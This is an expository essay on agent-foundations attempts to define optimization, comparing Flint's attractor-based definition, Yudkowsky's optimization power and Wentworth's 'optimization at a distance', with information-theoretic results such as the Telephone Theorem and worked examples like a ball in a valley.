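# Optimization at a distance: must an optimizer's target lie outside the optimizer?

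## Why would anyone call a ball in a valley an optimizer?

Optimization, in ordinary technical use, means making something as good as possible by a given standard. For example, a program might look for the lowest value of a function, or an engineer might adjust a nail factory until it makes more nails for the money. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to describe agents and their goals mathematically, use the word more broadly, for any process that steers part of the world towards particular outcomes. In this sense, a chess program steers the board towards positions in which it has won, and builders steer a pile of timber towards a house. These researchers are interested in optimization partly because the danger of a powerful AI system would lie in how strongly it could steer its surroundings. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page on the field's research problems,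 reports that no formal definition is generally accepted yet.

A ball in a valley is one of the cases that make "optimizer" hard to define. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed on the way down. It therefore has much of what people find striking in purposeful behaviour: a single end, many routes to it, and recovery from interference. Yet few people would call the ball an optimizer, and a definition that groups it with a chess program seems to have left something out. One proposed remedy is to require that an optimizer steer something outside itself, on the grounds that a ball only settles its own position.

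### Flint's definition

The definition that most openly includes the ball is Alex Flint's, from *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint wanted a single account to cover a computer solving an optimization problem and a team of humans building a house. He defined an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve from any configuration in a set B, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set T inside B. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. The system must also keep this tendency despite perturbations, which are changes that someone or something imposes while it is running. If a perturbation moves the system from one configuration in B to another, it must still head for T.

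Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, stepping repeatedly downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest at the answer. The program starts at x = 1, and each step subtracts one-thousandth of the slope. If someone pauses it halfway, replaces the current estimate with another number and lets it continue, it still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most programs would crash or print a wrong answer. Flint took the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. From −1 the program goes to minus the square root of two. From exactly 0 it stops at once, because the slope there is zero, and from 25 each step overshoots by more than the last, so the estimate never settles. This error doesn't undermine the definition, and it illustrates Flint's point elsewhere that every basin has a boundary, outside which the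 system either settles somewhere else or doesn't settle at all.

The ball satisfies the definition just as well. The system is the valley and the ball, the basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. A push may change the ball's position or speed, but it still comes to rest at the bottom. Flint accepts that this is optimization, but calls it a weak degree of it because the ball tolerates only a narrow range of perturbations and would stop rolling if, for example, it turned into a cube.

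Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target stays the same, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot will carry the ball over it. Flint concludes from these two cases that there is no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that don't. There is a gradient of robustness, with the lone ball near one end and the ball with its robot some way along. The robot also brings new weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling. An equally small change, such as reversing a sign in the code, would leave the robot working but make it move the ball to the highest point.

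A tree shows that an optimizing system need not contain anything like a robot. Flint imagines a sealed 100-metre cube of space with fertile soil at the bottom and one tree in it. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms in that cube are a uniform haze. A tiny fraction contain a living tree, and an even smaller fraction contain a full-grown one. Starting from a seed or sapling, the contents of the cube move towards an arrangement with a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes which full-grown tree results, but one still results, and even a tree cut down at the base can send up a new trunk.

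Flint's definition also excludes some things, such as a capped bottle. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan 2018, crediting Abram Demski) uses the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions based only on effects. The cap makes water far more likely to stay in the bottle, yet it is just a rigid object. The capped bottle fails Flint's definition because its basin and its target are the same set. The water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. Flint excludes a rock on a beach for the same reason, since its molecules merely stay bound together. Requiring movement from a large set into a small one therefore excludes the rock but not the ball.

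Billiard balls in motion fail for another reason: moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because when nudged it follows a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one, although this verdict depends on which forces one counts as part of the system. Flint is not quite consistent about satellites, since later in the same post he gives one in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states into which a system settles. His earlier judgement is better, because an ideal orbit does not draw neighbouring orbits towards it.

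### Three measures and no separate optimizer

Flint proposed comparing optimizing systems in three respects. One is robustness, which is how many dimensions one can perturb a system along, and how far along each, without changing where it tends to go. A self-driving car will recover if someone sets it down on a different street, but probably not if someone scrambles the memory that holds its code.

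Duality is the extent to which one can divide the system into an engine, which does the optimizing, and an object, which the engine optimizes. The division is easy when a robot moves a vase, because the robot copes with many changes to the vase but few to itself. A tree can't be divided this way. Flint considers whether the DNA might be the engine and decides against it, because every cell carries a copy, altering a few copies does little to the tree's growth, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it and the roots and leaves that feed the cell.

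Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give a system a different target while keeping it an optimizing system. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers will make it put the vase somewhere else. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require rewriting the genes in all its cells at once. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball settle elsewhere in its valley. Of the three measures, this one separates the ball from the robot most clearly, and Flint suggests, in passing, that it may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

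The measures rest on Flint's view that optimization belongs to whole systems, engine and object together, and that we should not expect the question "is this part an optimizer?" to have an answer. He compares this to a planet going round a star, where it would be odd to ask which of the two is doing the orbiting. He used the view to answer another of Filan's cases. A person without a working liver could not earn money, so a definition based on effects might class the liver as an optimizer of its owner's bank balance. For Flint, the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, the liver is a necessary part of it, and nothing more needs to be said. Filan replied in the comments that a liver does optimize some things, such as the stability of the body's chemistry, and that he had only denied that income was one of them. His reply seems fair, since people do ask what a part is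 for and get sensible answers.

Flint's definition includes the valley in the system along with the ball, so it needs no boundary between a system and its surroundings. Requiring the target to lie outside the optimizer means drawing that boundary, which Flint declined to do.

The definition is also less new than its vocabulary suggests. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, an attractor is a set of states that a system evolves towards from a range of starting points and stays near after small disturbances. Flint says that his concept is very close to this. A critical review that accompanies *The ground of optimization* argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If every configuration in the basin leads to the target, a system pushed to another point in the basin will still reach the target, just as if it had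 started there. The same is true of the robot, because a valley with a barrier across it is another configuration of the whole system, and the robot's skill means that the basin includes such configurations.

A ball in a valley is about the simplest attractor there is, so any definition of optimization based on attraction alone, not just Flint's, has to count it as an optimizer. The reviewer objects that such a definition leaves out learning, which is what matters about agents. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A class that ignores this difference would include both bacteria that spread infection and a planet with runaway warming, dangers that call for quite different remedies. Flint did not dispute the general point. When a commenter asked whether a black hole swallowing its galaxy would count, he answered that it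 would, much as a ball rolling down a hill does, and that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

Another commenter pointed out that the target's size relative to the basin depends on how one describes the system's configurations, and Flint's definition has no rule for choosing a description. Suppose one adds to the description of any system a thousand idle variables that reset to zero at every step. The basin now includes every setting of those variables but the target includes only one, so the system appears to be a very powerful optimizer.

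### Optimization as improbability

An older definition starts from the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, supposed that one knows how an agent ranks the possible outcomes and asked how small a target the agent has hit. Count the outcomes at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one that came about. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

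optimization power = log₂ (number of all outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome that only one random try in a million would match represents 19.9 bits of optimization. When outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, we weight them instead of counting them, so the result depends on the weights. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, makes this dependence explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

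Flint defines optimization by how a process behaves when something disturbs it, and his definition doesn't require an agent. Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely the final state is, which he can't calculate without a preference ordering. His measure also comes in degrees from the start, while a configuration is either in Flint's target set or outside it.

Counting bits does not by itself rule out the ball as an optimizer. If we divide the valley floor into 1,024 equal patches and say that the ball "prefers" lower ones, its coming to rest in the single lowest patch counts as 10 bits of optimization. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky allows talk of preferences only if it shortens the description of what happens and no better description does without it. If a coin always lands heads, it adds nothing to say that the coin wants to land heads. He wrote that talk of optimization is useful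 when an observer cannot predict the intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

He returned to the ball in *Optimization*, an entry he revised in May 2026. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict its eventual win much more easily than its next move, and the best explanation of each move is that it leads to a win. The reverse is true of a ball on a rugged mountain. It rolls in the steepest direction, allowing for momentum, until it gets stuck in a pit. Someone who assumed that it would steer around the pits to reach the foot of the mountain would predict its path badly. Stockfish is therefore more of an optimizer than the ball.

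The contrast is persuasive for a mountain with pits but weaker for a smooth valley with one lowest point. If someone jostles the ball at random, an observer can't predict where it will be in two seconds but can predict with confidence where it will be in ten minutes, which is very nearly Yudkowsky's own condition for talking of optimization. He can still answer that "it rolls downhill and friction slows it" is a short mechanical description that predicts the same result, so talking about preference adds nothing. On that answer, whether the ball counts as an optimizer depends on what else the observer knows.

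Filan objected to making the definition depend on what an observer can predict. He granted that the bottle cap is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's view, since "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal would. But someone checking whether a program contains an optimizer may have the source code and be able to calculate everything the program will do. If optimizers had to be unpredictable, nothing in the program would count as one once that person understood it.

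### The repairs on offer

One response is to accept that the ball is an optimizer. *Defining optimization* treats attractors as optimizers, but classes them as "boring optimization" and considers a narrower class, agents, to be the interesting one. Flint's gradient from ball to robot is a version of the same approach. The approach is consistent, but it shifts the whole difficulty to defining "agent". The reviewer's demand for learning is one attempt to say what being an agent requires.

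Filan would decide whether a system is an optimizer by looking at how it works inside. He counts gradient ascent, which is the square-root program's method run uphill, as an optimization algorithm because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. He would like a definition that can be applied to a program without running it, but in a later review of his own post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one. Steady improvement would not be enough to distinguish gradient ascent from a ball rolling with friction, because the ball steadily reduces its mechanical energy as it descends. The definition would need a further criterion, perhaps that the system compares alternatives.

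Others exclude the ball by appealing to energy or life. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Francis Heylighen which, like Flint's, treats goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor. To exclude a ball in a bowl, Heylighen restricted the term to systems far from equilibrium, which persist only while energy flows through them. This also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns move about and behave in ways that meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness, because Lenia has no explicit energy variable. Anyone who thinks a simulated creature can have goals will see that as a fault. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses life as the dividing line, on the grounds that atoms, billiard balls and rivers take no action to counteract perturbations. Flint agrees about billiard balls on a flat table, and that much is right. But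 a ball in a valley returns after a push, so this reason excludes it only if "action" means more than returning.

Retargetability could also serve as a requirement, though Flint offered it as a measure. A robot would pass easily and a ball would fail, but a tree does poorly too, and few people would group trees with balls.

The remaining repair concerns where the target is. In *Optimization at a Distance*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed focusing only on systems that optimize something far away from themselves. He states this proposal in terms of causes and information, not life or energy, so explaining it requires three tools.

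### Three tools

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In a graph of a wall switch, a lamp, the daylight outside and the brightness of a room, arrows run from switch to lamp, from lamp to brightness, and from daylight to brightness. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point. The graph can still represent feedback if each quantity has a separate point for each moment. The position of a ball at noon then has an arrow to its position one second later, which has an arrow to its position a second after that.

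An intervention, written do(A), sets the variable A from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. On the graph, this means deleting only the arrows that lead into A. Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days, storms follow on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 20 per cent of the others, and a barometer always reads correctly. If the barometer reads "low", the probability of a storm, P(storm | reading = low), is 0.8. If somebody turns the needle to "low" by hand, the probability, P(storm | do(reading = low)), is 0.5, the same as on a random day, because turning the needle doesn't change the air pressure. The difference matters for optimization because a system steers a variable only if setting the system's actions differently would change that variable.

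Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable tells about another on average. For variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y together, p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. When X and Y are independent, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is zero. Suppose that a ball starts at one of eight marks along a valley, each equally likely. A sharp photograph at the moment of release identifies the mark and so carries 3 bits about it. A blurred one that distinguishes only the left four marks from the right four carries 1 bit. A photograph of the ball at rest carries none, because the ball ends at the same place whichever mark it started from.

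## What does it mean to optimize something at a distance?

Wentworth begins with a causal graph that contains an agent and its surroundings, and separates the two with a line he calls a Cartesian boundary. Arrows into the agent are its observations, and arrows out of it are its actions, which steer some of the variables towards particular values. Many models of agents have this form. It suits a chess program well because the program affects the board only through its moves.

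Wentworth needed a model that would also apply to things nobody designed. In an interview the same month, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he gave the bacterium *E. coli* as an example. Biologists talk as if it collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions, but their equations for it describe only how physical quantities change over time, with no term for a goal. He wanted a way to work out from such equations what the system is trying to do. He therefore couldn't assume in advance where the system's boundary lies or what counts as an action, and he found that the usual model goes wrong in three ways.

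### Skin, cars and rocks

All over the surface of a human body, even in the hair, molecules bump into molecules of air. Each bump is an arrow across the boundary, so it counts as an action or an observation in the model. Most people would count at most the general feeling of temperature and pressure that the bumps produce together.

It is also unclear where the boundary should go, because no single physical surface fits all of Wentworth's examples. He says that when he drives he often identifies with the car and not with his body, and that if he lost a limb he would stop identifying with it. He has also heard that potty training upsets small children because they are throwing away something they still regard as part of themselves.

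The rock is the case most relevant to the ball. We can draw a boundary around a rock and call whatever crosses it actions and observations. We can then say that the rock is optimizing its actions, because it "wants" to do exactly what it does. The model allows this for a rock, a puddle or a cloud, since every system succeeds at doing what it does. Wentworth objects that we don't ordinarily think of something as an agent unless it is optimizing something in the environment, away from itself.

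### How far is far?

Wentworth excludes such cases by requiring the target to be distant. On his definition, two parts of a causal graph are far apart when many layers of other variables lie between them. If someone starts planning on Monday for a party on Saturday, the layers could be snapshots of the whole world at successive moments, since Monday's phone calls can affect the party only through the state of the world on Tuesday, Wednesday and so on. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns to act so as to collect a numerical reward, can also have a distant target. If the reward arrives later, the program's present actions affect it through a long causal path in the environment, even though we don't usually think of the reward as far from the program.

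Four months later, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth described distance in terms of Markov blankets nested one inside another. A Markov blanket is a layer around a set of variables that screens them off from everything else. Once you know the values in the layer, learning more about the variables inside tells you nothing more about those outside.

Neither version sets a scale. The time from noon on Monday to noon on Saturday can be divided into 120 hours or 432,000 seconds, so the number of layers depends on who draws the graph. Wentworth acknowledges that there are usually many ways to draw it. Antoine de Scorraille, correcting a reader's misunderstanding, wrote that the distance need not be in space or time, and that it was a general notion Wentworth had not yet fully formalized.

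The idea that distance might matter came from Adam Shimi, who asked in *Locality of goals* (2020) how far from a system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. For the goal "my sensor reads 23", checking the sensor is enough. "Keep the room at 23 °C" requires checking the room, and "no deaths from cancer" requires checking the whole world. Shimi used this distance to classify goals, and still counted the nearest ones as goals. Wentworth made distance a condition for an optimizer to be interesting at all.

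Wentworth applied the condition strictly. Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about nearby variables, and suggested that it would nearly always have to influence distant things as a means. Wentworth replied that if the agent didn't care about distant things even as a means, he probably wouldn't care about the agent, which would stay in its corner of the universe and mostly not affect him. His reply gives a reason to ignore the agent but doesn't deny that it optimizes, so anyone who drops the word "interesting" from the external-target requirement is making a stronger claim than Wentworth did.

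### Actions as what arrives

Wentworth deals with the hair and the car by using his earlier Telephone Theorem. According to the theorem, distant parts of a graph affect each other only through a summary, usually a small one, which consists of the information that survives the many layers between them. He then redefines an agent's actions as the summary that travels from the agent to distant variables, and its observations as the summary that reaches it from them.

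Suppose that on Monday the host phones twelve friends and asks them to come at eight on Saturday. The calls have many other effects, such as warming the phone and moving the air in the room. By Saturday nearly all of these have dissipated, but the twelve friends still know when to come. On Wentworth's definition, the invitation is therefore an action, but moving the air is not. Collisions between hair and air don't count either, except insofar as they change something like the room's temperature or pressure.

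The position of the boundary now matters less, because information that survives every layer is much the same whichever layer we call the edge of the agent. People in a town fifty miles ahead care about roughly when a driver's car will arrive, and that doesn't depend on whether we draw the boundary around the driver's skin or the car's bodywork. Wentworth suggests that we could even stop treating the boundary as a particular cut through the graph. But moving it to a different part of the world might still change which agent we were describing.

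However, small events can have large consequences, and the commenter Pattern gave viruses as an example. Wentworth agreed and concluded that physical size is an imperfect guide to whether an interaction matters. His definition can cover the virus. If the host infects a friend on Monday and several guests are ill on Saturday, the infection belongs in the summary. But then the infection seems to count as one of the host's actions, even if the host knew nothing about it.

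In the comments on *Distributed Decisions*, a follow-up post, Wentworth conceded that a summary probably has to meet further conditions before it counts as an action. He had not established a causal direction to distinguish actions from observations, which could be a serious problem where the agent and its surroundings jointly determine part of the summary. He also didn't yet have a precise idea of the lengths, times or other distances over which information had to survive.

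Shimi worried that if an agent observes whatever is in the summary, the definition seems to assume that the agent already has the right concepts for describing the world. He suggested that an agent's observations might come from the summary without including all of it. This correction is sensible, since people often receive information they can't interpret.

Influence can persist over a distance without steering anything towards a target. Leon Lang imagined sending the text of the Bible into space by laser, in a beam that might never hit anything. The text would persist for as long as the beam did, and Lang was inclined to call this optimization. That description is defensible if the sender picked the text, because the distant light then has a pattern that somebody chose. But a laser driven by random noise could carry just as much information equally far without anyone steering the light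 towards anything.

### Many small actions

Wentworth compares optimization at a distance to a phased array, a group of small antennas that engineers control together so that their waves add up to one large wave that travels far. Similarly, an optimizer takes many small actions, spread over space and time, whose effects add up at a distant target. The host's phone calls, shopping and cleaning are each minor, but together they produce a party.

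In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth calls the distance to the target the "height" of this picture and the spread of the actions its "width". A company has a lot of width. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at one assembly-line station in Shenzhen, but if that station spends an extra ten cents on each item, the cashier must end up charging about ten cents more. Although each employee acts mostly on local information, the company can still steer distant outcomes.

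It is harder to say what "far from itself" means when an optimizer is spread out. A customer in New York is far from the part of a company in Shenzhen but within arm's reach of its cashier, so whether the sale counts as distant depends on which part of the company you measure from. David Johnston noticed a related difference between his view and Wentworth's. He thought of interesting optimizers as those that affect big pieces of the environment, where "big" is relative to the agent's size, but the agent's size does not seem to matter in Wentworth's scheme.

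The commenter tailcalled objected that the array has no long chains in which an agent and its environment repeatedly affect each other. Tailcalled considered handling such chains well one of the harder parts of understanding agency. Wentworth answered that the picture easily generalizes to a combined transmitter and receiver, and that this was obviously the right way to model agents.

His answer improves the picture more than it improves the theory. If the baker rings on Wednesday to cancel the cake, a host who receives messages as well as sending them can find another baker. But nothing the host sent out on Monday contained the call to the second baker, because that call depended on news that arrived in between. A single summary travelling from agent to target cannot include that news.

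### With and without the rock

One reader, Bird Concept, doubted that Wentworth had found the real reason why a rock is not an optimizer. Bird Concept proposed that an optimizer is something that makes the systems it encounters much more likely to end up in some narrow range of states. For example, a messy room is sometimes cleaner after a person has been in it, and a bowl of sweets soon empties when a child is near it. Neither change would be at all likely without the person or the child. A rock in the corner of the room has little effect on which states the room is likely to end up in.

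Wentworth replied that this was exactly the intuition behind optimization at a distance. He added that one could arguably interpret the rock as optimizing itself, but that this is not an interesting kind of optimization, and that the rock optimizes nothing outside itself.

Comparing what happens with and without an object gives a better reason for looking outside it than Wentworth's original remark about how people use the word "agent". If we take the rock away, we can still examine the room but not the rock's own state, so the comparison can only cover things other than the object. Passing this test isn't enough to make something an optimizer, though, since Filan's bottle cap passes it easily.

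Another commenter, ryan_b, suggested that the rock is optimizing for still being a rock in the future. This is awkward for Wentworth because his notion of distance includes time as well as space, so tomorrow's rock is many layers away from today's. To exclude tomorrow's rock as a target based on its location, he needs a separate requirement that the target be outside the system, in addition to being far away.

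### Can every distant goal become a near one?

Wentworth himself had raised an objection when Shimi first suggested the idea. Let A be the agent's action, X the distant variable that the agent cares about, and u(X) a number for how good each value of X is by the agent's standard. For each action one can calculate the average of u(X) that results from setting A to that action:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

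The E stands for expected value, which is an average weighted by probability. The calculation works backwards from X through the intermediate layers, a technique called dynamic programming. An agent that maximizes u′ over its own actions makes the same choices as one that maximizes the expected value of u over the distant X. Any distant goal is therefore equivalent to a goal about one's own actions, which seems to remove the distinction between the two.

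Suppose the host can order a cake on Monday or not. There will be a cake on Saturday with probability 0.9 if the host orders one and 0.1 otherwise. The host values a cake at 1 and no cake at 0, so u′(order) is 0.9 and u′(don't order) is 0.1. Someone who didn't care about Saturday, but valued ordering at 0.9 and not ordering at 0.1, would make the same choice.

Wentworth replied that the equivalence need not hold in the other direction. Suppose that on Monday the host either whistles or hums on the way to work, and prefers whistling, so that u′(whistle) = 1 and u′(hum) = 0. An equivalent goal about the cake would have to assign values to "cake" and "no cake" that give whistling the higher average. But if the probability of a cake is 0.3 either way, both actions have the same average, 0.3 × u(cake) + 0.7 × u(no cake), whatever the values are. So the host is optimizing something nearby, and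 no goal about the cake is equivalent to it.

Shimi recalled an intuition that there seem to be more ways to optimize nearby than to optimize one particular distant thing. Adding a third action supports this. Suppose the host can order from a reliable baker, an unreliable baker or nobody, and the chances of a cake are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A host who enjoys dealing with the unreliable baker can rank that action highest, but a host who cares only about the cake cannot. If that host prefers a cake to none, ordering from the reliable baker ranks first. If the host prefers no cake, ordering from nobody ranks first, and if the host is indifferent, all three actions tie.

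The reply is correct, but the example works only because whistling has no effect on the cake. Suppose whistling raises the chance of a cake from 0.300 to 0.301, perhaps because it occasionally reminds the host to order one, while humming leaves it at 0.300. If we value a cake at 700 and no cake at −300, the expected value is exactly 1 for whistling and 0 for humming, so the taste for whistling now counts as a goal about the cake. Few actions have zero effect on everything that follows them, so a usable condition would have to specify how much influence is enough, or which utility functions are too contrived to count.

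Changing the circumstances is another way to tell the goals apart. If the baker goes out of business, a host who wants a cake will try elsewhere, whereas one who simply likes placing that order will keep trying to place it. u stays the same, but one has to recalculate u′ because the effects of the actions have changed. An observer who watches the host in one unchanging environment cannot tell which goal the host has. Testing for robustness can therefore distinguish goals that distance alone cannot.

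### A necessary condition and a missing proof

Wentworth offered distance as only one of several necessary conditions for optimization. He wrote in the comments that some boundaries are clearly more natural than others, but that he was not yet trying to say which. He also named robustness to changes in the environment as a necessary condition that the post did not address. He needed it to exclude a rock that has distant effects because a person presses buttons according to its state, since such a rock meets the distance condition.

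*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* discusses a theorem that Wentworth hoped for, about systems that robustly steer far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of possible states. The theorem would show that such a system very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 to anyone who stated it precisely and proved it before Wentworth did.

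Commenters soon found systems that have distant effects but no such contents. One pointed out that a black hole steers far-away things into a small set of states. Flint listed a pathogen that leaves a large population coughing and a nuclear bomb, though he doubted that the bomb's high-entropy result was a small part of the state space. Adam Jermyn replied that the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, so the theorem might need to require actions that suit the starting situation. He added that a pathogen that doesn't evolve will eventually lose to immune systems and vaccines. Flint thought this was well put. Both replies exclude systems whose effects are distant enough, the bomb and the unevolving pathogen, because they don't adjust to circumstances.

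Wentworth also acknowledged a gap in the 2022 post. He had dismissed one counterargument, but had not shown that his condition is nontrivial, meaning that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't. He promised to show this within weeks, but the proof does not seem to have appeared in that form. *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, the sequence that contains the post, has four later entries, and none has a title that refers to such a proof. The next entry proves that an optimizer can't have a greater effect on a distant target, measured in bits, than on its own outputs. Even a system with no distant effect satisfies that limit. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth remarks that a utility function over a rock's own state and surroundings that evening would not describe the rock well, but he doesn't argue the point.

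Two posts from 2024 come closer. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers agents for which only long-term results count, and finds that the values one can assign to earlier states are then "no longer so arbitrary". *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, considers a world where the current state and action completely determine the next state, and only the state at a final time has value.

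In such a world, a goal about the final state can rule out some behaviour. Suppose a system can reach either of two final states, x and y, from each of two starting points, and it goes to x from one and to y from the other. If x is better than y, going to y is a mistake, and if y is better, going to x is. Both choices are optimal only if x and y are valued equally, and then any choice between them would be optimal too. Although such a goal concerns what happens late, it need not concern what happens outside the system, since the final state can include the system's own condition.

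## How can influence reach a far-off target?

When the host rings twelve friends on Monday, the invitation lasts until Saturday, although the air stops carrying the host's voice almost at once. Wentworth's account of actions depends on this difference, which two theorems explain. One limits how much information a distant variable can carry about its source, and the other limits how far an optimizer can shift that variable. Both assume that influence travels one way, so an optimizer that reacts to new information has to be treated separately.

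### What survives a game of Telephone

In the children's game of Telephone, each player in a line whispers what they heard to the next. The words are usually scrambled by the end, but Wentworth notes in *The Telephone Theorem* that you might still be able to guess how long the original message was.

Suppose the first player picks "cat", "dog", "horse" or "zebra" with equal probability. Each player whispers the word to the next, but one time in ten swaps it for the other word of the same length. The original word contains 2 bits, one for its length and one for which of the two words of that length it is. The word received carries 1.53 bits about the original after one whisper, 1.32 after two and 1.08 after five. The figure approaches 1 but never falls below it, because the length never changes.

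The theorem applies to any chain of layers M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where M₀ is the source and each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The layers might be shells of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a gas at successive moments. In every such chain,

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

This is the data-processing inequality. Anyone who hears "dog" could roll a ten-sided die and swap the word on a one, exactly as the next player would. Since rolling a die can't teach you anything about the original word, the next player's version can't contain more about it than yours does. The proof calculates in two ways how much two neighbouring layers together reveal about the source:

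I(M₀; Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ) + 0

I(M₀; Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The first line has a zero because layer n + 1 adds nothing about the source once you know layer n. The last term in the second line is what layer n would add about the source if you already knew layer n + 1. It can't be negative, and it equals the information lost in that step.

All these losses together can't exceed the amount of information at the start, so they must eventually dwindle to almost nothing. Far along the chain, whatever information remains therefore passes from layer to layer almost perfectly. The Telephone Theorem describes what perfect passing requires. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves it for variables with finitely many values. Two neighbouring layers carry equal information about the source if and only if there are functions f and g such that

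f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

and each function keeps everything that its layer reveals about the source. If the players forgot everything except the length of the word, both functions would count letters. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth put the result in one sentence: quantities that stay the same from layer to layer, at least in the long run, mediate all long-range interactions.

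In a sealed, insulated box of gas, for example, the molecules collide chaotically, so their arrangement soon stops mattering, but the total energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same. Someone who wants to affect the gas an hour from now can heat it or let some of it out, but carefully arranging the molecules would be a waste of effort.

Some changes along the way don't destroy information. The air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but someone with a thermometer can correct for the difference if it is predictable. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information about the toaster's temperature.

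The theorem is less informative than the gas example makes it look. The proof's function is just the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the source after seeing a given layer. Leon Lang, in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, therefore called half of it tautological, since predicting the source from a layer requires keeping only what the layer implies about the source. He also pointed out that the proof covers information that stops declining at some layer, whereas real information may keep declining ever more slowly, as it does in the word game. And he had no idea how to find quantities like energy or message length in an arbitrary system. These criticisms of the proof seem right to me, though the gas example shows that convenient quantities sometimes exist.

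### Safety in numbers

Information can also travel far when no single carrier preserves it. In Wentworth's example, you cut two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, throw the original away, and then do the same with each new piece, round after round. If each cut has a typical random error of 1 mm, the errors along a single line of copies typically add up to about 10 mm after 100 rounds.

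The average length of all the strings in a round drifts much less. Its typical error is 0.71 mm after one round, 0.87 mm after two and 0.94 mm after three, and it never exceeds 1 mm however long you continue. Each round has twice as many strings as the last, so the new errors cancel more completely and the average changes less, even though no string exactly matches the one it was cut from. Wentworth suspected that some averaging of this kind is responsible whenever a quantity becomes constant only in the long run, but he had not proved it.

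The host benefits from copies too. If one friend forgets the time of the party, eleven others can supply it.

### How much of an optimizer's effect arrives?

Mutual information describes a source that might have sent any of several messages. To measure what an optimizer did on one occasion, we need to compare the result with what would otherwise have happened. In Wentworth's example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of the 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, which leaves the marble equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots on the lower side. This halves the number of possible slots twice, so it counts as 2 bits of optimization.

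The general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and Q is the reference distribution, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) ÷ q(x) ]

Each of the marble's 4 slots has probability 1/4 under P and 1/16 under Q. The ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2, so the average over the 4 slots is 2 bits.

Now let M₀ be the optimizer's direct outputs and M₁, M₂ and so on the layers between it and a distant target. Wentworth assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases, so each layer responds to the one before it in the same way under P as under Q. Writing Pₙ and Qₙ for the two distributions at layer n, his theorem is

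D(Pₙ₊₁ ‖ Qₙ₊₁) ≤ D(Pₙ ‖ Qₙ)

The proof resembles the previous one. We calculate the divergence between the two cases over layers n and n + 1 together, in two ways. If we start with layer n, the total equals the divergence at layer n, because the next step works identically in both cases. If we start with layer n + 1, the total is the divergence at layer n + 1 plus a non-negative term. The divergence at layer n + 1 therefore can't exceed the divergence at layer n.

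Information theory textbooks relate this inequality to the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference is complete disorder, any order someone imposes tends to fade, as when a tidy room gets messy again.

The bits can disappear quickly along a line of unreliable relays. An optimizer always sends a 1, whereas in the reference case 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each relay passes the signal on but flips it with probability 0.1. The last column of the table uses a different reference case, in which the line always sends 0 without the optimizer.

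| Relays passed | Probability that a 1 arrives | Bits, compared with a fair coin | Bits, compared with always sending 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

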